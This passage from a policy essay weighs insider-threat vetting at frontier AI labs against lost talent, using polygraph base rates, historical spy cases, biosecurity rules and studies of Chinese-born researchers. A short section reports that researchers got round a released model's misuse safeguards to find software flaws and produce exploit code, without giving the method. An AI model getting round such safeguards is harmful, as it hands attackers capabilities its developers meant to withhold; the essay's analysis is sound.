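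Openness let the attacker in, but it also helped to catch them. Freund needed nobody's permission to take the software apart, and other volunteers quickly joined the analysis. If a frontier lab's staff planted something similar in its private code, no outsider could stumble on it. But the public had been able to inspect the backdoored release for a month before Freund did, and Przymus and Durieux note that he was lucky. He might never have looked if the attacker's code had run half a second faster.

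It is hard to know how often this happens. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, writes that decades of experience show free-software communities seldom ship openly hostile code. That is reassuring about most volunteers, but because the XZ backdoor was discovered by chance, there could be others nobody has found.

Someone had to do years of real work to earn the access used in the attack. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make such attacks simpler. An attacker with capable AI agents could now maintain dozens of small projects under different names and wait to see which become important. The programmer's best evidence in her own favour, a long record of good code, would then be a weaker sign of commitment.

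### False applicants and insider theft

Some people already apply to AI companies under false identities. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning deserves more weight because it also describes something that has already happened.

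A false identity is a problem for graded vetting as well as for open entry. An investigator who checks the debts and foreign contacts of an invented person, or of a real person whose identity the applicant has borrowed, may find nothing wrong. Labs therefore need to establish who the applicant is before other checks are of much use. An employer that judges applicants only by their code has the least protection, because it does not need to know their real names.

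Other thieves work under their own names, as the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets did. His case and the unproven one against the OpenAI engineer cannot show whether people hired for their code steal more often than people with impressive degrees. The conviction does show that a good career does not always keep a skilled person honest, since the engineer risked his job at Google to take the files.

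## Does vetting pick out the right people?

Vetting means looking for a few dangerous people among many harmless ones, and their rarity causes most of its false alarms. Suppose one employee in a thousand is a spy, a share statisticians call the *base rate*. A check that wrongly accuses only 1 per cent of loyal employees will accuse about ten of them for every spy on the staff.

### The polygraph and the ten spies

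In the best-known worked example, from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a government gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the chart to judge whether the person is lying. The council generously assumed that a random spy would look more deceptive than a random loyal employee 90 per cent of the time.

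Examiners still have to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. The committee calculated the results for a strict threshold, which catches most of the spies, and a lenient one, which passes most of the loyal staff.

| Result | Strict: spies | Strict: loyal staff | Lenient: spies | Lenient: loyal staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

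Under the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail, and about 1 in 200 of them is a spy. Under the lenient threshold, only 41 people fail and about 1 in 20 of them is a spy, but eight of the ten spies keep their access.

If p is the base rate of spies, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal employees who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.16, this comes to 0.5 per cent. For it to reach 50 per cent with the same share of spies failing, only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees could fail. That would require a far more accurate test than the committee thought a polygraph could be.

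Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Under the strict threshold, passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, and under the lenient one only to about 1 in 1,250. The committee worried that officials would relax other precautions because everyone had passed.

The same test would be much more useful after a theft. If one of ten people must have taken a file, and the error rates stay the same, someone who fails under the strict threshold has a 36 per cent chance of being the thief. The questions are also clearer. An honest employee knows whether they took the file home yesterday, but may be unsure whether a careless remark years ago counts as revealing a secret.

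Doctors deal with a similar problem by giving a second, better test to everyone who fails the first. If a second check had the same error rates as the polygraph, and its mistakes were unrelated to the polygraph's, 262 people would fail both, about six of them spies. But the committee knew of no such follow-up test and found no serious research on combining methods. Repeating the polygraph would help less, because a person whose heart races under suspicion will probably fail twice. There is also some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups react in ways that look deceptive, which is worrying when the workforce includes many immigrants.

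Real polygraphs are probably worse than the one in the example. The committee based its estimates on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes in which nobody had much to lose by lying. A trained spy may also learn to control the responses the machine measures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while doing it.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces roughly a tenth as many false alarms, and it weakens security only slightly if the people left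 out had no access to important secrets.

### What carries over to background checks

The formula applies to any check, including a credit report or a search of intelligence files, but each has its own error rates. Mistakes in a background check are easier to correct than mistakes in a polygraph test, because an investigator who finds an unexplained debt can ask about it, look at bank records and talk to the lender, while a polygraph examiner has only the chart.

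Security clearance also has a different aim. Officials refuse people who might become a risk, so their rules can justify turning down a heavily indebted applicant who would never have sold a secret. A lab that loses a good engineer this way may still count it as a false positive, meaning a trustworthy person wrongly marked as a risk.

Officials refuse few people outright. In the fiscal year 2021, the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases, of which 1,810, or 0.22 per cent, ended in denial or revocation, according to Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. Some of those cases were not about clearances. The Federation of American Scientists summarised official figures for 2014, in which the denial rate was 9.2 per cent at the National Security Agency, 6.5 per cent at the CIA and 0.1 per cent at the FBI. The agencies count denials differently, so the figures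 may not be comparable.

A low refusal rate limits the harm to innocent people, but it does not show how many spies get through. Nobody can measure that directly. People who are refused never get the access they might have misused, and clearing a spy who is never caught looks like a correct decision.

The government has done little to measure it indirectly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because there were no measures of the quality of investigations. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined data from seven agencies on how long clearances take and found more than 60 per cent of it unreliable.

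Studies of known spies fill part of the gap. Herbig's (2017) *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. When they began, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not; the status of the other nine is unknown. People with clearances have far more secrets to sell, so their larger number is weak evidence against vetting. A third of those without clearances worked through an accomplice who had one.

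Known spies are also extremely rare. Only 37 of the people in Herbig's data who began spying between 1990 and 2015 held clearances, while GAO counted about 5.4 million people in cleared or sensitive positions in 2022. Other spies must have gone uncaught, but if the true rate were as high as 1 in 100,000, a check as accurate as the strict polygraph test would still flag 20,000 loyal employees for each spy it found.

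Frontier labs may have a higher rate, because a foreign intelligence service would rather have one person at a leading lab than ten in an army supply office. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that labs face a serious insider threat because many of their researchers are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government pressures people through their families. That pressure is a good reason to ask applicants about relatives, but not to refuse everyone who has them. Suppose, for illustration, that family in China makes a person ten times as likely to steal, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A lab that turned away all such applicants would reject 999 harmless people, probably including the self-taught programmer, for each thief it kept out.

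### Fuchs, Hall, Oppenheimer and Qian

The early nuclear and missile programmes made vetting mistakes in both directions. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1934 a German consul told the British police about his politics, but MI5, the domestic security service, gave little weight to an accusation from the Nazis. It let him join Britain's secret atomic research in 1941, and he began passing information to the Soviet Union that year. When he moved to the American project in 1943, officials there relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. He gave the Soviets detailed information on the plutonium bomb.

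MI5 investigated Fuchs again after the war and cleared him. In 1949 American codebreakers found evidence against him in old Soviet telegrams, and he confessed the next year. MI5's mistake in 1941 was one of judgement, because it already had the most important fact in its files.

A better investigation would probably not have stopped Theodore Hall, an American-born Harvard student who joined the laboratory at Los Alamos at 18. Investigators would have found little in his past except some student politics. He offered his services to the Soviets in 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The same telegrams exposed him, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him.

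Both men passed hurried checks at a time when the Soviet Union was an ally and officials worried mainly about Germany. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about modern clearance investigations, though Hall's still shows how little a check can reveal about a very young person.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had a much longer file. Army security officers objected to him in 1943 because his wife, his brother and several friends had been communists. The general in charge of the bomb project overruled them. The new Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In 1954, after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the commission's hearing board found him loyal, but the commission voted four to one to revoke his clearance.

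Oppenheimer had given security officers a false account of an approach on behalf of the Soviets, so the commission had some grounds for concern, but it had already known about this in 1947. The National Research Council calls a test reliable if it gives consistent results. The process failed that standard, since the commission reached opposite answers in 1947 and 1954 from largely the same facts. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

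Qian Xuesen is harder to classify. He was a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military. In 1950 the American government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to return to China, officials detained him and then kept him in the United States for five years. After they let him leave in 1955, he led China's missile programme.

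Qian's career after 1955 cannot show whether the accusation was right, because losing the clearance changed that career. Someone who believed the accusation could treat his later work as proof, but he might have stayed in California if the government had left him alone. In that case, the check helped to create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

### Who may handle anthrax

A more recent test of vetting comes from biology, where it covers thousands of ordinary researchers. Since 2003 almost anyone in the United States who wants to work with *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous, has needed a *security risk assessment*. The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases for legal grounds for disqualification. These include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use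 and commitment to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism are also disqualified unless they are permanent US residents.

The FBI has found such a fact in well under 1 per cent of applicants. It does not interview colleagues or judge character, so the result depends much less on the reviewer than it did in Oppenheimer's case. But a person with no record can pass whatever their intentions, and each approval lasts for up to three years.

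People who argue for stricter vetting most often cite Bruce Ivins. He had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland for about two decades when someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. He kept his access for years after the risk assessments began. In July 2008 he killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and the FBI concluded that he had carried out the attacks alone. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later studied his medical records. They found a history of disturbing behaviour that should have kept him out of such work and that the Army could have discovered if it had looked.

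The evidence against him has gaps. The FBI traced the anthrax to a flask in his care, partly by genetic analysis, but in 2011 another National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish that origin. Other people had access to material from the flask, and no witness saw him prepare or post the letters. The Army overlooked warnings in its employee's records if he was guilty, but if he was innocent, the case shows how persuasive a psychiatric history can look to investigators who already suspect someone.

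The same investigation had earlier produced a clear false positive. For years the FBI pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, and the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest". The government cleared him in 2008 and settled with him for about $5.8 million.

After Ivins's death, officials considered a national *personnel reliability programme* for people who work with dangerous pathogens. Such programmes already covered staff who handled nuclear weapons. They typically combine background investigations, medical and psychological evaluation, drug tests and continuing supervision. A supervisor can suspend someone's access over a worrying change in behaviour.

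In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on the misuse of biological research, recommended against a national personnel reliability programme for scientists working with the most dangerous agents. The board found little evidence that such measures could predict which scientists would become dangerous, and feared that they would drive good researchers out of the field. It preferred to strengthen what laboratories already did, such as checking references and encouraging staff to report worrying behaviour. The government later went somewhat further, and since 2013 it has required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

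A Pentagon research centre reached a similar view of psychological tests ten years after the board. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists. It found solid evidence that certain traits, such as a lack of empathy and a tendency to hold grievances, are linked to insider attacks. But only a small minority of people with those traits ever attack, and applicants who want a job will try to hide such traits. Testing every applicant would be premature, although the specialists favoured testing more people in the most sensitive positions.

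### Deterrence and continuous monitoring

Supporters of vetting can accept the arithmetic and still argue that checks deter people as well as sort them into spies and non-spies. Some people may never apply because they expect an investigation, and others may decide against stealing because they expect another one. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably has some deterrent effect.

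Checks also produce confessions. Time's *Unmasking America's Spies* reported that a Pentagon polygraph programme had uncovered 22 security risks in three years, 11 of whom admitted spying for foreign governments. Most of the people tested had already passed the normal checks. This is a success, but it may owe little to the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. Such deterrence depends on the test's reputation, so it should weaken as people learn how often the test is wrong, and it would work least well on a trained agent who already knows.

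The other reply is that vetting can continue after hiring, which is when most known insiders became disloyal. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, after a costly divorce and more than a decade at the agency. Herbig describes how Nicholson failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led to surveillance and his arrest a year later.

The government is now replacing its periodic reinvestigations with *continuous vetting*, in which computers keep searching public and official records and send an alert if, for instance, the police arrest someone with a clearance. An arrest or a new debt is a better starting point than a suspicious chart because it is a fact about the individual that an investigator can look into. The base rate still matters. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a lab's 2,000 employees every year, investigators would have to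 clear 20 innocent people a year. This is manageable if an alert leads to a private conversation, but much less so if it leads to suspension.

Continuous checks miss people who leave no trace in the records. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to find a job with access to secrets. He later got a Top Secret clearance at the State Department, where he memorised documents or took notes, and he accepted no payment. He and his wife spied for about 30 years. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor in Hawaii, reported his Chinese lover as a foreign contact, as the rules required, but changed her name to a man's.

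In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) accept that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk at AI companies. They quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said defending against sophisticated insiders required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". They ask companies to report on vetting separately from access limits and monitoring.

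Background checks don't protect against an outsider who takes over an employee's account, for example by tricking a loyal engineer into revealing a password. Delaney and colleagues list training against such tricks separately from vetting. Labs can also require a physical security key to log in and a second person to approve the copying of weights. Monitoring for unusual downloads would help against both hijacked accounts and dishonest employees, which is an argument for funding it before deeper background checks.

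### Using AI to check academics

The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wants to automate more of its vetting of the researchers it funds, including AI specialists. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) had criticised the existing system. C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news site, reported that the department had two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions in the auditors' sample lacked documents that could reveal troubling foreign ties. In January 2026 the department ordered its officials to find tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring, according to its announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

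Two people cannot review 27,000 awards, and even with software to screen them, they could get more alerts than they can handle. Suppose 27 of the awards involve a serious hidden tie, and the software finds 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 22 real cases and 1,350 false ones, so each overseer would have nearly 700 files to read.

An earlier attempt shows what the false ones might look like. According to C4ISRNET, a House committee used AI to help prepare a report on military-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper by an author with ties to the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded, but the paper had only cited research that the American military paid for.

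People made similar mistakes under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration's campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped nearly all the charges. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that investigators had confused co-authorship with direct contact and old affiliations with current ones. Software trained on citations and affiliations could repeat these errors much faster.

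It could also learn from where officials have looked before. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) notes that 570 of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence at the National Institutes of Health involved China. Many of these allegations may reflect real Chinese recruitment, which sometimes targets researchers of Chinese descent. But officials who look hardest at Chinese ties will also find mostly Chinese cases. None of the five research agencies that GAO examined, including the Pentagon, had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination were adequate.

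The Pentagon publishes part of its vetting method. Stony Brook University's *Department of Defense (DoD)*, a guide for its researchers, lists participation in foreign talent programmes and funding from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran among the factors reviewers consider. But the Pentagon told C4ISRNET that it does not disclose the specific criteria or how it weighs them. An honest professor would therefore have trouble correcting a mistake in the review, as with a closed committee.

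David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that carries out most federal background investigations, defends automation as a way to help reviewers find the important cases among many duplicate alerts. He wants human analysts to judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who campaigns for tighter research security, would use AI for laborious work such as comparing the organisations on disclosure forms with official blacklists. A reviewer can check such a match in a few minutes, but finding out whether two people who share a byline have ever worked together takes much longer and often requires a knowledge of Chinese.

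## What does exclusion cost in talent and discovery?

If investigators mistake co-authorship for a foreign tie, one professor may lose a grant, but a rule that excludes a whole nationality deprives the field of all the work those people would have done. Governments often restrict people and results together, but the losses are different. A lab that excludes someone loses that person's work, while a lab that hides a result deprives everyone of what others would have built on it. A lab can impose either restriction without the other. For example, it could publish all its methods and still employ only citizens.

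### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

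On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stating that it would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the government control exports of emerging technologies. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. Other agencies did not review the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress no such review was required.

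The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including its foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped build them.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Officials later said Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and Anthropic had not taken them seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused when the administration told him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow bypass that gave attackers nothing new.

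Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners away from an ability they could already get from a Chinese model. The tests do not show that Mythos 5 was harmless, since Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

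Officials' stated reasons concerned what users could make the model do, not spying by Anthropic's staff. The order covered employees through the deemed-export rule, but it is uncertain whether that rule applies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that recent regulations suggest letting someone use a model does not "release" the technology behind it, although employees who work directly with the weights may be a different case.

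Just Security cites a report in The Information that some officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order. After Lutnick's letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

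On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but he kept the controls on Fable 5. For four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version designed for the public. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

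There seems to be no public estimate of how much research the company lost. The direct loss was probably small, because the order lasted 18 days and did not affect older models. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again, so a foreign engineer choosing between a lab in San Francisco and one in London must now consider that the US government could suddenly cut off access to the work.

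Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the same rule to every lab would make frontier models unprofitable and possibly illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. That is probably too strong, since labs could apply for licences and the letter of 26 June shows that the government can exempt a company's staff. But a lab whose engineers were waiting for licences would still fall behind competitors without that delay.

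### Who does the work

*Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a common estimate of how much American AI depends on foreigners. Using AI papers from 2010 to 2021, it lists the 100 most published researchers at American institutions, the 100 most cited, and the 100 who scored highest on an index combining the two. The lists overlap and together contain 217 people, of whom 70 per cent were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

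About three-quarters of these researchers worked at universities when they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. Many of them probably taught the people who now build frontier models, but they are not a sample of those people.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, covers a broader group of researchers, those with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. Researchers with first degrees from China made up 29 per cent of the group in 2019 and 47 per cent in 2022. The Economist applied the same method to the 2025 conference and found a share of 51 per cent.

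The share among authors working in America is more relevant to the cost of exclusion. It was 27 per cent in 2019 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*) and 38 per cent in 2022 (VnExpress, *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*).

| Study | People counted | From China, all countries | From China, US institutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading US researchers, papers from 2010–2021 | Not covered | 23% |
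| MacroPolo, first edition | 675 NeurIPS authors, 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| MacroPolo, second edition | 867 NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 47% | 38% |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 51% | About 35% |

The fall from 38 to 35 per cent may be noise, because MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points for the whole 2022 sample and a larger one for subgroups. First degrees are also an imperfect guide to origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out that someone who grew up in Nanjing and took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American. Self-taught programmers without degrees would be hard to count.

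Conference papers may also be a poor guide to frontier labs, which publish less and less. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the credits included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the original researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

These percentages do not show how many people a ban would exclude. The export rules do not count citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and many foreign-born researchers are one or the other. An American with a master's degree from London could also count as foreign-educated in CSET's study. The share who would need a licence is therefore well below 70 per cent, but only the labs know the exact figure.

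The figures in "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which uses conference data from 2024 and 2025, are too unreliable to use. Just Security credits MacroPolo with one of them, that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing new on its site. Version 3.0 also contradicts the original data. It gives the share of China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 as 16 per cent, while the first edition gave 37 per cent. According to The Economist, the share working in China was 68 per cent by 2025.

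The mistake matters because the false figures make the American position look much stronger. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a finding by Carnegie China, a research centre, that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 per cent in 2022 to 34.2 per cent in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent. Excluding Chinese researchers always hurt American labs, but more of those researchers now have a good alternative at home.

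### Chinese-born scientists and the China Initiative

Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in America stayed through years of suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the first MacroPolo sample who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

A count like this gives every researcher equal weight, but a country can lose a great deal when a single one leaves. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went back to China to found Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Sheehan and Zhuang note that such decisions are often personal, so suspicion may not be why he left.

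The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 and ended it in February 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American researchers at American universities just as the initiative was ending. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. These figures do not measure how many people actually left or stopped applying. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer.

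*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used career histories and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to lower the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent.

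The drop in new students fits Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that people already in America mostly stayed. It is also harder to notice than departures, because no lab loses a current member when a 22-year-old never applies. The Economist reports that Purdue University recently withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. If those students would have become good researchers, American labs will notice the loss in about five years.

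In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) analysed the publications of more than 113,000 scientists to study the effects of the National Institutes of Health's investigations of foreign influence, which also began in 2018. Scientists who had worked with people in China became less productive than those who had worked with people in other foreign countries, especially after accounting for the influence of their papers. Most of these scientists were never investigated, so the effect seems to have spread well beyond the accused.

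None of these studies isolates the effect of the China Initiative. Visa restrictions, a trade war and the pandemic came in the same years, and Chinese universities were improving quickly. Publication counts also don't capture any benefit from thefts the campaign may have prevented.

### Research on anthrax and Ebola after 2002

The American rules on dangerous pathogens offer a longer record. Congress tightened them in 2001 and 2002, after the anthrax letters, and added the FBI check on people who work with select agents. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the change. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules did not cover, as a comparison.

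Each year, more scientists published more papers on both select agents, and new authors kept entering the field. Approved institutions did not become gatekeepers for the rest, although Dias and colleagues had expected a few to do so. However, authors left the field faster than before, while *Klebsiella* researchers did not. Work with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because such research is the least dangerous kind.

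The largest effect was on cost. Each paper took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before.

The background checks do not explain all of this. The rules also required laboratories to install locks, keep inventories and submit to inspections. Meanwhile, Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence, and a field whose funding rises suddenly will usually get less from each extra dollar. Some of the money paid for secure buildings that would be useful for decades, or for vaccine development, which produces few papers. Dias and colleagues measured the combined effect of the new rules and new money, and their data cannot fully separate the two.

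Still, the study shows that a restricted field can look healthy while becoming much less efficient. A government that counted only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm. Frontier labs are also growing so fast that their output would probably keep rising even if strict security wasted a large part of their budgets.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Daniel Gross, an economist, studied what happens when the government keeps inventions secret but leaves the inventors in their jobs. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications. The orders barred inventors from publishing their inventions or applying for patents abroad, and the office stopped processing their applications. Most of the orders covered advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government cancelled nearly all of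 them when the war ended.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross compared inventions and fields heavily affected by the secrecy orders with others that were not. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made inventions harder to commercialise and reduced later work that built on them. But the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government wanted.

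Of the three cases, this one shows the cost of hiding results most clearly, because the orders did not exclude anyone from research. It also suggests that secrecy can work, at least for a few years. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Officials did not choose inventions at random, and an important radar patent might have had an unusual history even without an order. The war also gave inventors a rich customer for secret work, the military.

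A frontier lab that keeps a method secret can still sell models built with it, so unlike an inventor under a secrecy order, it keeps a strong reason to invent. The loss to everyone else may be similar, because outsiders must rediscover the method before they can improve it or find its faults. Withholding Louis Turner's paper on plutonium prevented other physicists from building on it, but it also prevented Germany from doing so.

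### Waiting for a clearance

Clearances exclude people by making them wait. In late 2024, the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most of the investigations. The actual wait may differ, because GAO found agencies' timing data unreliable. Eight months is a long time in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

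Officials can shorten the wait by granting interim access after a few early checks. But an applicant with relatives abroad is less likely to get it, because foreign ties are among the slowest things to investigate. The programmer might wait much longer than an equally skilled colleague from Ohio, even if both were eventually approved, and a start-up could easily hire her in the meantime.

Foreigners face a more basic problem, because only American citizens can get a full clearance. A 1995 executive order lets officials give a non-citizen limited access to particular classified information for a compelling reason, but this is rare. A Chinese student who finishes an American PhD at 28 could be close to 40 before her clearance investigation began. Chinese applicants often wait years for permanent residence, and most permanent residents must then wait five more years to apply for citizenship.

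Few jobs at frontier labs require a clearance today. If labs required government clearances for everyone who works on their best models, as some security proposals imply for the most sensitive roles, they would lose many of these people for most of their productive years. They would lose less talent with technology control plans, which restrict only particular tasks within a job.

### Weighing lost talent against theft

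Supporters of exclusion reply that a country can also lose its lead through theft. A foreign researcher may make a lab somewhat faster, but a single stolen training method could give a rival months of progress in an afternoon. On this view, the studies above measure the losses from exclusion but not the theft it prevents.

Opponents of exclusion answer that it also helps China. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from a technology think tank in Washington, describes the contest for AI talent as largely zero-sum, since China loses a researcher each time one moves to America. This is slightly overstated, because some people turned away from the United States will go to Canada or Britain, and a researcher who publishes in California also helps readers in Beijing. But a Chinese engineer dismissed by an American lab may well join a Chinese one and use what she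 learned there.

Nobody seems to have measured the losses from theft and exclusion on one scale. The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property estimated in 2017 that intellectual property theft, including counterfeit goods and pirated software, cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. That figure covers every industry, and the commission did not compare it with the losses from keeping people out. Studies of scientists count papers and departures instead. Comparing a paper with a stolen file would require knowing how much each changes a country's lead.

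A rough calculation shows which facts would decide whether a lab should exclude foreign nationals. Suppose a lab of 2,000 people, a third of them foreign nationals, is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, and a theft would erase the whole lead. If excluding the foreign nationals slowed the lab's work by 10 per cent, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year.

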